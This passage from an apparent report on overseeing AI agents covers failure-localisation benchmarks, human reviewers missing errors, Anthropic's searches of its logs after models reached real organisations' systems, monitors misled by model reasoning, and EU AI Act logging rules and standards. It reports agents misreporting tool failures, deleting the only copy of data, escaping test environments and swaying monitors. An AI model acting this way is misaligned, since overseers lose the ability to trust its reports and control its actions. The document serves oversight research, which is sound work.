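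Later methods did better, especially on the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a model for the task and reached 37% to 43% on those runs, but only 21% on the runs of a hand-built system. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of methods on the same 126 runs, and the best found the right step in 45.2% of them.

Part of the difficulty is that logs can be incomplete. Those in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers can't reliably diagnose at least 21% of its failures for this reason. They built another test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete traces. A model that could search the full trace found the right step in 30% of cases, but in only 17% when it had neither the agents' inputs nor the description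 of the system. Rerunning the agents from suspect steps raised the 30% to 33%.

Newer models still have trouble finding mistakes in long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues built a test called TRAVERSE by having people mark the first mistake in coding and computer-use runs that averaged about 30 steps. The best of six leading models found it in 27% of failed coding runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best scores to about half. A much smaller model trained on the human labels did better than these models. Using a more capable general-purpose model may not help much, since *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also found that switching to GPT-5.1 didn't consistently improve results.

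The only very high score comes from a test on planted mistakes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the faulty step in a run by comparing the wording of the run's steps.

| Test | Failed runs | Origin of the mistakes | Best exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | Natural | 14.2% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams, 2026 | 126 | Natural | 45.2% |
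| TraceElephant | 220 | Natural | 33.3% |
| TRAVERSE, coding | 306 | Natural | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | 541 | Natural | 32.3% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | Planted | 90.9% |

The program that scored 90.9% on planted mistakes scored 27.1% on TraceElephant's natural ones. Differences in run length and the amount of training data explain some of the drop. The runs with planted mistakes had about six entries each, so a random guess was right about 31% of the time, compared with 9% on TraceElephant, and the program had far more of these runs to learn from. Even so, a company that tests its log reviewer only on injected faults could badly overestimate how well it will do on real ones. On unfamiliar agent frameworks, the program found the right step in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

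Zhao and colleagues add two cautions about scores on such tests. A low score may mean that the reviewer is weak or that the log lacks the evidence, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Reviewers may also score well because of how the test was built. Zhao and colleagues had collected lists of agents' permissions and asked reviewers to find the unnecessary ones. In one of the six sources, the necessary permission always came first, so a rule based only on order got a perfect score.

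Human experts find the task hard too. The three who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. In TRAVERSE, about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. Exact-step scores can therefore understate how useful a method is, since an operator may need only the right part of the trace.

### People reading traces

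Those experts knew that every run had failed, whereas an ordinary reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used it for three tasks and could intervene at any time. Working with the agent, they got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

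In a second study, another twelve people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. Giving overseers a tidy outline of each run is therefore risky, because the outline can leave out the step that failed.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to assume that a clearer log leads to better decisions.

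In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. Participants checked code rather than logs, but some of the defects were much like unsignalled failures because the faulty code passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks (39%), and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed.

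In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. A reviewer of the bank's logs could also choose a check that can't expose the problem, such as confirming that every request returned "ok" without comparing any balance with the account.

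Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower reviewing finds more defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, so experience seemed to help.

A recent failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, reviewers of a mostly reliable agent will be least careful when a rare failure occurs.

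Researchers know much less about how people review at work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

### Anthropic's searches of its own logs

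Anthropic's 2026 reviews are a rare public example of a company searching its own logs on a large scale. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, by the next day, the company had found three incidents in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

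The search was quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before a competitor's announcement prompted anyone to look for it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the incidents either. Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts (its word for traces) or the network logs more thoroughly. It also wrote that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

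The July search also missed a batch of runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, partly because there were so many and partly to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts requested by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found more runs that had had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

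Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of sources. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known cases is only partly reassuring, because four cases are a small test of a search method. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The company also already knew what these four looked like. And a filter for web addresses can find only failures that involve the internet, so the result doesn't show how often an agent invented a figure or misreported a timeout.

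Reviewers can find the right transcript and still misread it. In its July report, Anthropic accepted the models' written reasoning that the systems they had reached were part of a simulation. After closer analysis, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have based such strong claims only on what the models wrote. An overseer who had read only the July report would have had a milder view of what went wrong.

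In another case, a false tip went to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September. That was longer than it took to confirm the three cases in July's report.

### Can software read every run?

Software can check every run in place of human readers, and Anthropic's second search shows that this is feasible even for hundreds of millions of transcripts. Getting the software to recognise failures is harder.

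Ordinary code works best when it can compare the agent's claim with an independent record. In Advani's main experiment, code could identify every failed run because the researchers had specified the correct final state of the database. A live service has no such specification, but it can still make narrower checks, such as whether a refund the agent announced exists. Advani suggests direct checks like this where the stakes are high.

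Keyword searches are much less reliable. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Commands that delete files are routine in most logs, so a reviewer has to work out what was in the directory and whether another copy existed.

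A language model can consider that context, but the text it reads can also mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed one of the July cases because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Advani found a similar weakness in both the judges and the word-counting program. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

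False alarms are the other problem. On TRAVERSE's coding runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, and 61% of its flags were correct. That sounds tolerable, but about half the runs in the test had failed. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 also flagged about 55% of the correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 17% of them and found far fewer failures. Suppose a company has 1,000 similar runs, of which 100 failed. At the same rates, the results would be:

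| Judge | Failures found | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 18 | 493 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 68 | 153 |

With GPT-5.5 as the monitor, people would have to check 575 runs, and only one in seven would be a real failure. At half an hour each, this would take almost 290 hours. Staff who keep opening harmless runs may well start to dismiss the flags. With Claude Opus 4.6, they would have fewer runs to check but would never see two-thirds of the failures. Newer models may do better, but the earlier monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* had the same problem.

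Advani's word-counting program would be cheaper to run, but the share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common the failures are. If 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes and the program flags 100 runs, it finds about 50 of the false successes and raises about 50 false alarms. If only seven are false successes, the program with the same settings would find about five and still raise more than 50 false alarms.

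Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A bank that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more work.

Companies can reduce the cost of review by doing it in stages, as Anthropic did, with a cheap filter first, then a model, then people. But nobody reads what the filter discards, which in Anthropic's search was 98% of the transcripts. To estimate how many failures the discarded transcripts contain, a company has to check a random sample of them against records from outside the agent.

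## Laws, standards and certification

Anthropic searched its own logs voluntarily. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some companies to log what their AI systems do and give regulators those logs on request. The Act also requires resilience to faults and testing before release. But no article requires companies to make an agent's tools fail on purpose, or to record what the agent did and said after a tool failed. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail, but the logging standards are unfinished.

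### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the law firm Cooley describes in two groups. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents by name, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its task. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is probably high-risk, which is doubtful for many agents. A bank's agent that tells customers their balance probably falls outside both of the Act's high-risk groups, as do the coding agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS. If the bank also lets its agent score loan applications, that use is listed in Annex III. A provider can still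 argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must then register the system in an EU database.

The duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds a loan-scoring agent for its own staff is both. If the bank instead buys the agent from another provider, that provider has most of the duties, even though the bank knows far more about which of its databases fail and how.

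### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the change. Member states had also been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess high-risk systems, and both delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

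Some agents may not have to comply even after the later dates. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Agents change often, sometimes because a supplier has updated the underlying model. Whether an agent from 2027 ever needs compliant logs could therefore depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

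### What each provision requires

| Provision | Main duty | Does it require fault tests? | Does it require a record of what the agent did after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic event logs | No | Only if relevant to a risk or to monitoring |
| Article 15 | Resilience to errors and faults | Not explicitly | No |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping logs, and monitoring by deployers | No | Only if the system already logs it |
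| Article 72 | Monitoring by the provider after sale | No | Depends on the provider's plan |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | No | Only as part of investigating such an incident |
| Annex IV | Technical documentation, with test logs | No, but it covers any the provider ran | Only for behaviour during tests |

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article doesn't mention errors, tools or messages to users.

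Suppose a loan-scoring agent queries a credit bureau for an applicant's current debts. The query times out, the agent uses last year's figure, and the bank turns the applicant down. A regulator could argue that the timeout belonged in the log because using old data put the applicant's rights at risk. The provider could reply that it had never identified that situation in its risk assessment.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for one use, remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list records little about failures. If a search found nobody because half the database was unavailable, the minimum fields would look the same as if it had correctly found nobody.

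Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to covering fault testing. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before release against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

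A provider that has never simulated a credit bureau outage would find it hard to show that its agent can handle one. But the provider chooses the metrics, so it could test only the accuracy of the agent's scores on complete files. The Act gives a regulator grounds to ask about outages but doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested for them.

### Where testing and logging meet

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to include test logs and signed, dated test reports. The results of any fault tests belong there. After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including resilience. The provider could use this data to compare how the agent behaves in use with how it behaved in fault tests.

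However, nothing requires test reports and live logs to be comparable. A test report might record that the agent disclosed a credit bureau timeout in 198 of 200 trials, while the live log contains only the application, the score and the time. Both could meet their own requirements, but nobody could use the log to check the test result.

The Act also sets different minimum retention periods for the two records. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but logs under Articles 19 and 26 only have to be kept for at least six months. A rejected applicant who complains after 18 months might find that the fault tests still exist but the log of the decision has been deleted. Other laws may require a longer period, and financial firms can keep these logs with the records that financial regulation requires.

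These retention duties cover logs that the AI system generates automatically, to the extent that the provider or deployer controls them. They don't appear to cover the independent records that an auditor would need, such as a log that the credit bureau or a separate gateway keeps.

### Who can see the logs

A provider must give a competent authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. The responsible authority depends on the agent. The EU's AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and it can demand information and carry out inspections. National authorities keep the main role for financial institutions, so one of them would normally oversee the bank's loan-scoring agent.

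Deployers don't necessarily receive every log, but the instructions for use must explain how to collect, store and interpret the ones available to them. According to *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act for engineers, deployers must use this information to monitor the system as the provider instructs. If they find that even proper use could present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

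Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, but the Act gives the applicant no right to see the log. In the example, a good explanation would mention the year-old debt figure, but the bank can mention it only if somebody recorded it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to regulators. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

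Most of the failures in the experiments on honest reporting would fall below this threshold. One applicant's wrong credit score might meet it if unlawful discrimination caused the error, but probably not if a timeout did. The 15-day period may also never start if a failure isn't signalled.

### The international logging standard

Standards are voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Two documents deal with logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, while the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the Act.

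ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage in June 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists the European version as a final draft. The earlier draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, went out for a vote in November 2025. That draft applies to AI systems in general and has three categories of events that trigger logging: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The first category includes software errors, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.

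The draft defines an error broadly, as any discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true one. A revenue total based on half the rows would therefore count, even if the tool reported success. But software can't log such an error unless something detects the discrepancy.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists what the logs should contain: error codes and messages, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, notifications to the user, escalation and recovery steps. Of all these texts, it comes closest to requiring a failure record. For the loan agent, that record would include the timeout, the switch to last year's figure and any warning to the bank's staff.

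VDE presents everything on the list as mandatory, but the draft's clause on content separates required from recommended information, and VDE doesn't say which items are which. An entry for "user notification" might record only that the agent sent a message, not the wording of the message.

The draft makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. A provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, and must specify how the system reacts if the log runs out of memory. Logs may also come from observers outside the AI system, so the draft allows an independent record. Third parties may see logs if they have permission and, according to VDE, if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

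### The European logging standard

*prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards committee CEN, is at an earlier stage. CEN sent the draft to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and the listed publication date is 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to implement the final text before the law applies to them.

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. This is useful for failure records because if the loan agent fails to warn staff about the timeout, the missing warning counts as an event. Many of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant were of this kind, such as a scheduled job that never ran.

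Other definitions in the draft are less helpful. It defines traceability as whether a regulator or provider can reconstruct enough to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that has been hiding timeouts since its first release could pass the first half of that test, because its behaviour hasn't changed. The definition covers only regulators and providers, not deployers or affected people, although one of the draft's purposes is to help deployers monitor the system.

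Risk also determines how demanding the requirements are. If a harm would be irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep the logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause, which could be well beyond the Act's six-month minimum. But "harm" here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. A provider might therefore conclude that it needs little logging for a wrong figure that causes a customer financial loss. A regulator could disagree, because the draft also recognises economic interference with rights.

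The draft standard defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, whereas companies that sell tamper-evident logs often use the word to mean only protection against later edits. A buyer who sees "integrity" in the standard and in a sales brochure could easily assume it means the same thing in both.

In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness from the bodies that develop these standards. A committee's choice between "required" and "recommended" could decide whether companies record retries at all, and few of the people affected will have seen the committee's discussion.

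### Guidance written for agents

The AI Act and both logging standards cover AI in general. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes a companion report about agents. The Consensus isn't binding, but more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of leading AI developers and government safety institutes.

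One of the companion report's ten principles is auditability, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them, so the information reaches a wider audience than under the AI Act. With a loan agent, bank staff might be able to see the timeout without asking the provider.

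Several principles cover parts of tool failure, but none is devoted to it. The companion report recommends monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It cites work by Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, that proposes stopping, asking a person, or retrying with a revised plan when software detects a failure. The report also advises deployers to simulate attacks by intercepting calls to outside services. The same technique could simulate an outage, but the advice concerns attackers, so a team could follow it without testing an ordinary timeout.

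Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs and an appropriate level of traceability, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate what the Act requires when they write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

They also describe several other frameworks:

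- Singapore's governance framework for agents, from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls for assurance after deployment that an agent still works as expected despite changes in its environment. An outage arguably counts as such a change. The framework also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour.
- The 2026 list of top risks for agents from OWASP, a software security organisation, includes cascading failures, in which one fault spreads from agent to agent. Its remedies include limits on how far the damage can spread and a check of every sensitive tool call against written rules.
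- The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST calls for explicit decisions on whether to deploy a system, based on minimum performance and risk thresholds. A company could make the results of fault tests part of that decision.
- China's cybersecurity standards committee asks operators of large models to keep logs of system and user activity. The country's computer emergency centre wants a complete audit of operations for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

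As Bengio and colleagues describe them, these frameworks are mostly meant to prevent or contain damage. The OWASP remedies would stop a faulty credit figure from reaching ten other agents only if a check detected the fault. An overseer couldn't learn from these remedies alone whether the first agent disclosed that the figure was old.

### What a certificate would show

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the technical documentation before release. The fault tests and the reasons for leaving events out of the log may therefore stay inside the company until a regulator asks for them.

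The EU has already recognised one relevant standard, EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, the European Commission announced in October 2026 that the Official Journal had published a reference to the standard. A quality management certificate can show that a company has procedures for testing, monitoring and correcting mistakes, but not that a particular agent told staff about a timeout. The attestations that EU authorities give banks after simulated attacks have a similar limit.

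A buyer who wants evidence of how an agent handles failures should ask what the certifier examined. The certifier may have only read the procedure for handling outages, which is much less work than causing an outage and comparing the agent's message with the tool's response.

### Room for judgment, or room to log what is easy

There are good reasons for rules to set the purpose of a log and let the company decide what it contains. A loan-scoring agent and a medical device fail in different ways, so a fixed list of fields would suit neither well. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 adds that developers can't fully know which events matter until a system is in use, and that these events change over time. Logging also costs money, can slow a system down and may collect personal data that nobody needs. The biometric list in Article 12 shows that a fixed minimum can omit failures even when legislators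 write it for one specific use.

Companies may log only what their software already produces. *Record-Keeping* recommends that, for each risk, a company first check whether its existing logs can track the relevant events, and then weigh the costs and benefits of adding new ones. This is sensible engineering advice, but it favours logging failures that tools signal, because detecting an unsignalled one, such as a truncated response, may require a second query or an independent record. The company pays for this extra detection, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and regulators.

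*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community site, objects that more detail doesn't help a regulator who has no way to check the operator's account. Its author, who develops a tool for verifying records, proposes a signed, numbered receipt for each action. If receipts 0 and 2 exist, anyone can see that receipt 1 is missing.

Numbering reveals a deleted receipt but, like a hash chain, can't reveal a failed call that the software never recorded. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is also building a tool for signing logs, goes too far in claiming that any scheme with outside keys and chained signatures will satisfy the aim of Article 12. It also goes too far in describing logs that a company could secretly alter as having no value as evidence, because a log that records a failure can still be used against the company that wrote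 it.

California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars support the worry about discretion, because companies decided what counted as a disengagement. The AI Act initially gives providers more discretion than California gave those companies. Its main safeguard is that a provider may have to defend its choices to a regulator, who could ask why the log contains every timeout but none of the agent's explanations. Regulators can't enforce Article 12 until December 2027, so it isn't yet known how strictly they will question such choices.

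## What an enterprise should record

Where the law leaves the contents of a log to the company, the experiments and incidents point to nine fields.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The call and its arguments | What did the agent ask for? |
| The raw response and its status | What came back, and did the tool declare a failure? |
| Expected and received data | Was the response complete and up to date? |
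| Retries and fallback sources | Which source did the answer finally come from? |
| Permissions before and after | What could the agent access, and did that change during the run? |
| The message delivered to the user | What did the agent tell the person who was waiting? |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Do earlier test results apply to this run? |
| The writer of the entry | Could the agent's own software have left something out? |
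| When someone noticed, and who | How long did the failure stay hidden, and what caught it? |

Software has to fill in the first eight fields on every run, including runs without an error status. Someone should add the ninth later as a new entry linked to the run, because editing the original entry would break a hash chain.

The expected-data field is the hardest to fill in, because the expected value has to come from somewhere other than the tool's response. It could be a count from a second system, the usual number of rows or a maximum age for the data. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a trace needs this field. The researchers injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems and gave the traces to five language models, which each ranked the most likely faults. The right fault was in a model's top three in 23 to 25 of 25 cases when a tool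 had returned an error. For corrupted data, it was in the top three in at most five of 25 cases, fewer than the seven or so expected from random guessing.

The researchers also gave the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison. This raised one model's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points, but detection of corrupted data fell by 5 to 15 points. So a normal run isn't enough for detecting corrupted data, and the record needs a specific value to check against. Four of the five models were small, and newer ones may do better.

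The permissions field should list what the agent could access, because an agent can lose access without receiving a refusal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds the rule that when agents delegate work, each step can only narrow the permissions. Suppose a manager can read all invoices, the manager's agent is limited to European ones, and that agent calls a second agent limited to invoices under $10,000. The second agent may then read only European invoices under $10,000. A log that names only the last agent omits the chain of delegation. Tallam has tested the core of the permission software but not the whole design on live agents.

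### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives companies a common format for recording how their software runs. Its traces consist of spans, each recording the start time, duration and status of one operation. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for model and tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. Some fields are "Opt-In", so the software leaves them out unless the company turns them on.

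| Field | What the conventions offer |
|---|---|
| The call and its arguments | Tool name recommended, arguments Opt-In |
| The raw response and its status | Error type required if the call ended in an error, result Opt-In |
| Expected and received data | No dedicated field |
| Retries and fallback sources | No dedicated field, but each attempt can have its own span |
| Permissions before and after | No dedicated field |
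| The message delivered to the user | Model's output Opt-In, but nothing on delivery |
| Versions | Agent version and requested model when available, served model recommended, instructions and tool definitions Opt-In |
| The writer of the entry | No dedicated field |
| When someone noticed, and who | No dedicated field |

By default, an OpenTelemetry trace leaves out both what the tool returned and what the agent told the user. There is good reason for this, since the text is often large and private. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference to it on the span. However, the documentation still has a "TODO" where it should define a common format for these references.

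Turning on every logging option still leaves gaps. The result field covers only successful calls, so there is no obvious place to record the text of an error message. The software may also shorten long messages before storing them, and a reviewer could think the tool returned a truncated response. Storing the original number of rows would prevent this mistake.

A company could record some of the missing information in OpenTelemetry's fields for evaluation results. These fields take labels such as "pass" and "fail", so they could hold the result of a completeness check. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries such results, so the company needs other software to do the checking. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, but acknowledges that a gateway misses any tool call that doesn't pass through it.

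The conventions are also still changing. According to Wang, they moved to their own repository in June 2026, and *NovaFabric* (2026) found no tagged release there on 28 August. The paper also notes that the field `gen_ai.system` is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. A dashboard that still uses an old name can show zeros without reporting an error.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions set formats and names but leave open whether the captured data is enough for governance. A supplier's promise that its agent is "OpenTelemetry-compatible" therefore gives a buyer little information about the evidence it will get.

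### How sampling discards failures

Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. One, head sampling, selects traces near the start of a run, for instance by keeping a random 5%. If an agent has 40 unsignalled failures in a month, a 5% sample includes two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none.

Tail sampling waits to see most or all of the trace, so it can keep every run with an error. OpenTelemetry gives an example configuration that keeps all traces with an error status and 25% of the rest. This works well for signalled failures, but it discards three-quarters of the runs that contain only unsignalled ones. *Gleaner* (2026) similarly criticizes existing tail samplers for relying almost entirely on coarse details of each span. The example configuration also sets a ten-second wait before the sampling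 decision, and an agent's run can easily last longer.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures among 1,030 traces from coding agents, all in code that had passed the first levels of checking. If no step in those runs recorded an error, the example configuration would discard about 128 of the 170. The study specifically searched for such failures, so they are probably less common in ordinary use.

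A sample of traces can't support a claim about every failure, and it probably won't include the run that a particular customer complains about. OpenTelemetry argues that 1% of the traces from a busy system can represent the other 99% very accurately, which is true for estimating how often something common happens.

A company would do better to keep the small fields, such as counts, statuses and versions, for every run and sample only the bulky text. Tail sampling can select traces by the value of a field, so the company could keep the full text whenever the received count differs from the expected one, plus a random share of the other runs. OpenTelemetry advises that software that uploads text to separate storage should do so whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. But if the sampler discards the span, the span's reference to the text is lost too, and the company needs another index to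 find the text.

### A request for 1,000 invoices

Suppose an accounts agent has to add up October's invoices. It requests 1,000 invoices from the accounting service, which returns 500 with a success status. The agent reports the total of those 500 to the finance manager as $212,400, when the correct total for October is $431,900.

A bare log might contain one line:

```
09:14:07  list_invoices  ok  820 ms
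```

A log entry may show a reviewer that the agent called a tool and that the tool reported success, but lack the details needed to reconstruct the event. Nian and colleagues describe such an action as covered but not recoverable.

A standard trace with the default settings adds some context:

```
agent            accounts-agent, version 4.2
model requested  model-a
model served     model-a-2026-09
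operation        execute_tool
tool             list_invoices
duration         820 ms
error.type       (absent)
```

The reviewer now knows which agent and model were involved, but the run still looks normal. If the company has turned on the Opt-In fields, the trace also contains the request for 1,000 invoices, the 500 that arrived and the agent's answer. A careful reviewer might notice the gap and suspect a failure, but couldn't establish that one occurred, because the 1,000 in the request is only a maximum and October may have had only 500 invoices.

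The full failure record could look like this:

```
request        list_invoices(month="2026-10", limit=1000)
response       ok, 500 invoices, full copy in separate storage
expected       1,000 invoices (ledger count, 09:10)
check          fail, 09:14
retries        none
fallbacks      none
permissions    all October invoices, before and after
delivered      "October's invoices total $212,400."
versions       agent 4.2, model-a-2026-09, prompt 17, tools 9
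written by     accounting service (response), gateway (message),
               harness (all other fields)
noticed        six days later, by the finance manager (added later)
```

The reviewer can now conclude that half the invoices were missing, that a lost permission wasn't the cause, and that the agent neither tried again nor warned the manager. The record also shows that the company's own check caught the gap within seconds, but that nobody acted on it for six days.

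The total matches the invoices the agent received, so the agent didn't make the number up, but the record doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the gap or ignored it. The ledger count could be wrong, for example if it includes cancelled invoices, so a failed check is a reason to investigate. Because the harness wrote the line about retries, an auditor who doubts it would have to check how many requests the accounting service received.

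### The summary an outsider would read

A customer considering this agent won't read thousands of such records, so a summary should give the fault-test outcomes for each type of fault. The figures in this example are invented, and every trial uses a different task.

| Fault | Trials | Correct answer | Reported a failure | Misleading answer | Misleading rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 300 | 214 | 86 | 0 | 0–1.3% |
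| Access refused | 300 | 0 | 297 | 3 | 0.3–2.9% |
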